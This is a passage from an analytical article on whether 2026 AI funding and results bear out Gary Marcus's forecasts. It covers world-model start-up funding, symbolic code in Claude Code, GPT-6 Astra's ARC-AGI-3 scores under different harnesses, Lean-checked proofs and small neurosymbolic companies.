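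AMI and World Labs did better than that, having started from almost nothing. Including Prometheus could change the result. Its $6.2 billion was 1.4% of the $440 billion that Crunchbase counted for 2025. To reach 1.4% again by September 2026, Prometheus, AMI and World Labs would have needed to raise about $9.6 billion, including about $7.5 billion for Prometheus. Riley lists Prometheus among the companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter. Whether the field's share rose or fell therefore depends on Prometheus, whose work may or may not count as world modelling.

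World-model start-ups didn't draw their funding away from LLM developers. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of all start-up funding in the first half of 2026, an unprecedented concentration. Start-ups outside AI lost share instead, as AI companies went from just under half of all venture money in the second quarter of 2025 to more than 70% a year later. That share fell to 64% in the third quarter of 2026, when no lab closed a round as large as those in the spring. Even in that quarter, the French LLM developer Mistral raised $3.5 billion, well over the combined total for AMI and World Labs.

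### The same investors on both sides

The biggest investors in world models also fund LLMs. Nvidia invested in AMI and World Labs, and put $30 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic. Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, about twenty times what AMI and World Labs raised from all their backers.

AMD is in a similar position. It owns World Labs and has an agreement with Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's AI chips, enough to fill several very large data centres.

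Chipmakers have reason to support both LLMs and world models, because LLMs use their chips and world models may use even more of them per customer. A successful world model would give Nvidia or AMD a second market without replacing the first. Deals that included corporate investors of this kind made up 87.9% of American AI venture investment by value, according to a PitchBook note that Huxiu cites.

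World-model companies could also suffer if the chipmakers cut back on investing. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November, and the company has since promised to be more "disciplined" with its investments. World Labs no longer has to worry about raising money, but AMI and most of the smaller start-ups will probably need another round before they have much revenue.

### Attention

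The general press took up the subject in 2026. Fortune ran a feature in its June/July issue by Goldman, who wrote that world models had gone from "a niche research idea to a central focus of the field". The AMD deal then received business coverage well beyond the technology press, and Su and Li appeared on Bloomberg Television.

Some of that coverage was partly about other things. The Straits Times headline begins with AMD's rivalry with Nvidia, and much of the article is about chips. The Batch, a widely read AI newsletter, covered Atlas's release in November but listed it last in its subject line, after Huang's resignation, a new Claude model and Anthropic's share sale. World models appeared regularly in AI news in 2026, though less often than LLMs, which appeared every day.

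No one seems to have published a sound count of world-model papers or conference workshops for 2026, so the evidence for growing attention among researchers is anecdotal. Counting paper titles that contain the phrase wouldn't be reliable, because developers use it so loosely. A better count would include only papers about systems that take an action as input and predict what follows, and would cover both 2025 and 2026.

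## Symbolic methods inside language-model products

Marcus presents Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, one of the two biggest LLM developers, as the best evidence for neurosymbolic AI. A user describes a change to a program, and the agent reads the files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that the job is done. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, from April 2026, Marcus gave Claude Code that title and credited its success to symbolic AI.

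### What Marcus saw in Claude Code

After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus singled out one part, print.ts. He describes it as a 3,167-line "kernel" made up largely of IF-THEN instructions, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. It runs inside a deterministic loop, so the same input always leads to the same branch, whereas an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. In an X post that TraeAI reproduces, he counted "53 symbolic tools" and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the whole product.

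Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a program that miscalculates where a sliding cup stops. The LLM reads the code and proposes an edit. Ordinary software carries out the edit exactly and runs the program's tests, which catch some mistakes. If a test gives 1.7 metres instead of 17 centimetres, the software sends the error message back to the LLM, which tries again.

Marcus concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. He added that this has "pretty massive" implications for how capital is allocated, since adding symbolic AI in the right places can achieve more than scaling alone. This comes close to the strong reading of his forecast, though he was arguing about where money should go, not reporting that any had moved.

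Critics reply that ordinary software around an LLM is not a new approach, since payroll programs are also full of IF-THEN instructions and nobody calls them AI. An X post collected by the ranking site Backlist points out that LLMs have had "neurosymbolic techniques", meaning tools, since at least WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model of 2021. Marcus had made a similar case for neurosymbolic AI in a 2025 post about LLMs that run Python code, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. In a discussion thread on that post, one commenter objected that by this standard the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

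Marcus denies that he has moved the goalposts. He had already written in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many. In May 2026 he wrote on X that he doesn't see the labs' use of symbolic software as a failure, and according to TraeAI's summary, he sees it as vindicating what he has argued for 30 years.

Marcus is right that he never called for abandoning LLMs, but his evidence about Claude Code is thin. A compiler or a test suite checks what the LLM writes, while much of any large program only moves data around and handles errors. Counting lines and branches doesn't separate the two. Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", and a reader who commented under his post took the 3,000-line function as a sign that the tool programs badly. He also didn't compare Claude Code with the same software running a weaker LLM, the obvious way to measure how much the software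 contributes. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so the product itself is not new work in 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an LLM released in September 2026, is a more interesting case, because here the model wrote the symbols itself.

The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the goal and how the game responds, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, but earlier in 2026 LLMs could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

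According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best result was 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. Both scores come from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves.

An LLM retains nothing between requests unless software supplies the earlier material again. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model write notes to carry forward, but any reasoning left out of them is lost by the next request. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve Astra's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't read and condense long conversations so that the model can keep working from them.

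ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
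| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this result and also corrects a comparison TNW had published. The 99.9% score had circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

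With the same harness, changing the model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping Astra at maximum effort added another 36 points, so TNW's headline goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no solutions to the games. It lets Astra keep work it has already done.

Harnesses matter for other models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the team's own open-source harness, against 30.16% for the same model on the leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize prefers a plain harness because simple software makes a model's shortcomings more visible and comparisons fairer. ARC Prize now intends to report scores from both kinds of harness.

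### How Astra wrote down a game

ARC Prize's analysts read the notes that Astra chose to carry forward and found that it had made up its own shorthand. One game, s5i5, has coloured mechanisms that change length and rotate when the player uses the right controls. Astra referred to each mechanism by the number of its colour. Its notes included these:

- `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1` describes the current state: the level, how far a part has rotated, and the length of mechanism 14.
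- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` says where the controls are. The last item means that the control at position (59,11) lengthens mechanism 14.
- `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan, with three changes to make in that order.

These notes play roughly the same role in the game as the written friction rule did for the sliding cup. They describe the current state and what an action will change, and a person can check every line. But nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule about mechanism 14, so Astra had to discover what the control did by playing.

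ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and one to predict where moving patrols would go. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The programs are a symbolic world model in a strict sense, since they compute what will follow from an action before Astra takes it. ARC Prize counts the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter.

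At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the same level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep outperforming AI on this measure because it assumed that a machine would need far more trial and error.

The shorthand comes from notes that Astra kept, and the Standard harness relies on these visible notes. Astra scored much higher when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. That reasoning may be full of the same shorthand or look quite different. ARC Prize can't see it, so outsiders can learn little from the near-perfect scores about whether Astra's best play depends on symbols.

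### Whose vindication?

Marcus responded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September, the day ARC Prize published its results. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates them. He marked the post as very tentative. Nobody knew how robust the ability was, which he considered the key question, and OpenAI had said little about how the system works. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

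Marcus thinks LLM companies mocked symbolic methods for years and have now adopted what he recommended, with their best systems writing rules, running programs and keeping explicit records of the state of a game. According to a summary in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said at a software-testing conference in 2026 that companies were doing this quietly while saying publicly that scaling would be enough.

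A supporter of scaling can use the same notes to argue the opposite, that people don't need to build symbols into AI. If an LLM invents a notation for each new game, then a good enough neural network will produce symbols when they are useful. Human mathematicians also use symbols, but that doesn't show that their brains contain a logic engine.

The disagreement is about where the symbolic structure came from. In Claude Code, the leaked loop and tools were part of the product before any user typed a request. In Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025), Marcus wanted people to write some of the rules, but in s5i5 Astra produced the structure itself during play. Astra therefore supports his claim that symbolic world models are useful, but counts against his view of how AI systems would get them.

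At the conference, Marcus listed further breakthroughs that AI would need, including better construction of world models and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. He expected them to take at least a decade. Astra already does a modest version of both, which is in some tension with that forecast. But the games are much tidier than real life. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

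It's fair to say an LLM learned to do this, but that doesn't prove scaling alone produced the ability. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI could have used more computing power, better training methods or training tasks that reward careful notes, and we don't know which.

### A proof checked in Lean

Mathematics offers a second test, because there the symbolic part is separate from the LLM and people wrote it. Lean is a programming language for proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, then shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from its rules. A confident tone has no effect on this check, so Lean is well suited to testing the output of LLMs, which are prone to hallucination. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they care about.

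In August 2026 OpenAI published a batch of Astra's proofs in Lean, including one that settled a problem from 1999. ZURB's *Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean* contrasts this with OpenAI's October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That claim collapsed within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, checked the details. Bloom also reviewed the August batch and called it "big news".

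Marcus can fairly count the combination as neurosymbolic, because a neural network proposes the proof and a symbolic program verifies it. He lists AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system for mathematics, as an example. But Lean was already available in October 2025, and a checker can't produce a proof, so the new ability was in the LLM. Lean may still have helped create that ability, since developers can use a checker during training to reward correct attempts.

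Such results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's premise in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that scaling brings diminishing returns. However, neither a Lean proof nor a score on ARC-AGI-3 can test that premise without figures for the computing power used in training. Marcus also made a broader claim in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, where he said that LLMs themselves had reached a "point of diminishing returns". A rise from 0.43% to 62.7% on the same test within a year does not look like diminishing returns from LLMs.

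AI's mathematical work that summer also had limits. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) credited AI with results at the level of PhD researchers, but judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, said Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

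Marcus's best remaining argument is about which tasks improve. He expected Astra to do best in "verifiable domains", where a program can check an answer. Proofs and puzzle games are both in this category. In September he knew of no AI that had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

### Neurosymbolic by design

Some researchers set out to combine neural and symbolic methods from the start. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for this approach in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, while conceding that the field is a "broad church". Joffe and Eliasmith (2026) presented *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* at the field's 20th international conference. Their system solves ARC puzzles by writing small programs about objects in a purpose-built language. Its design was inspired by the psychological distinction between fast intuition and slow reasoning.

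The main attraction of written rules is that they can be extremely cheap to run, as Case and Danger's purely symbolic program AlexNot shows. AlexNot attempts ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of grids before and after a hidden change. It searches by varying its best candidate programs, and hand-written pattern-matchers steer it towards basic ideas such as movement and counting. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for $0.000035 a task, which Case and Danger put at over 5,000 times cheaper than 2025 contest entries with similar scores.

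AlexNot was fast enough to combine with a neural network. It got through all 240 hidden contest puzzles in under five minutes, which left nearly all of the permitted computing time for NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle, while NVARC alone had won with 24.03%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The two scores may not come from the same puzzles, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough measure of what AlexNot adds.

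A variant called AlexNot-ODE recovers known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. It could in principle find a rule like the one for the sliding cup without a programmer writing it. But Case and Danger so far offer only design sketches for handling interactive games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

Very little money has gone to companies that use the neurosymbolic label. AUI, a New York company, describes its Apollo-1 as a neuro-symbolic model for conversations that have to complete a task. Its November 2025 announcement, *We raised $20M at a $750M valuation*, reports total funding of nearly $60 million but predates Marcus's forecast. Unreasonable Labs, which wants to speed up scientific discovery, pairs an LLM with what it calls "neurosymbolic mathematical abstractions" and has raised $13.5 million, according to Coverager's *Unreasonable Labs raises $13.5 million*.

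The two companies have together raised about $73 million, less than 4% of what AMI and World Labs raised in early 2026. Other start-ups may well use similar methods under another name, so the true total is probably higher. If Marcus is right about Claude Code, most of the money for neurosymbolic AI is in the budgets of Anthropic and OpenAI, where outsiders cannot separate it from spending on LLMs.
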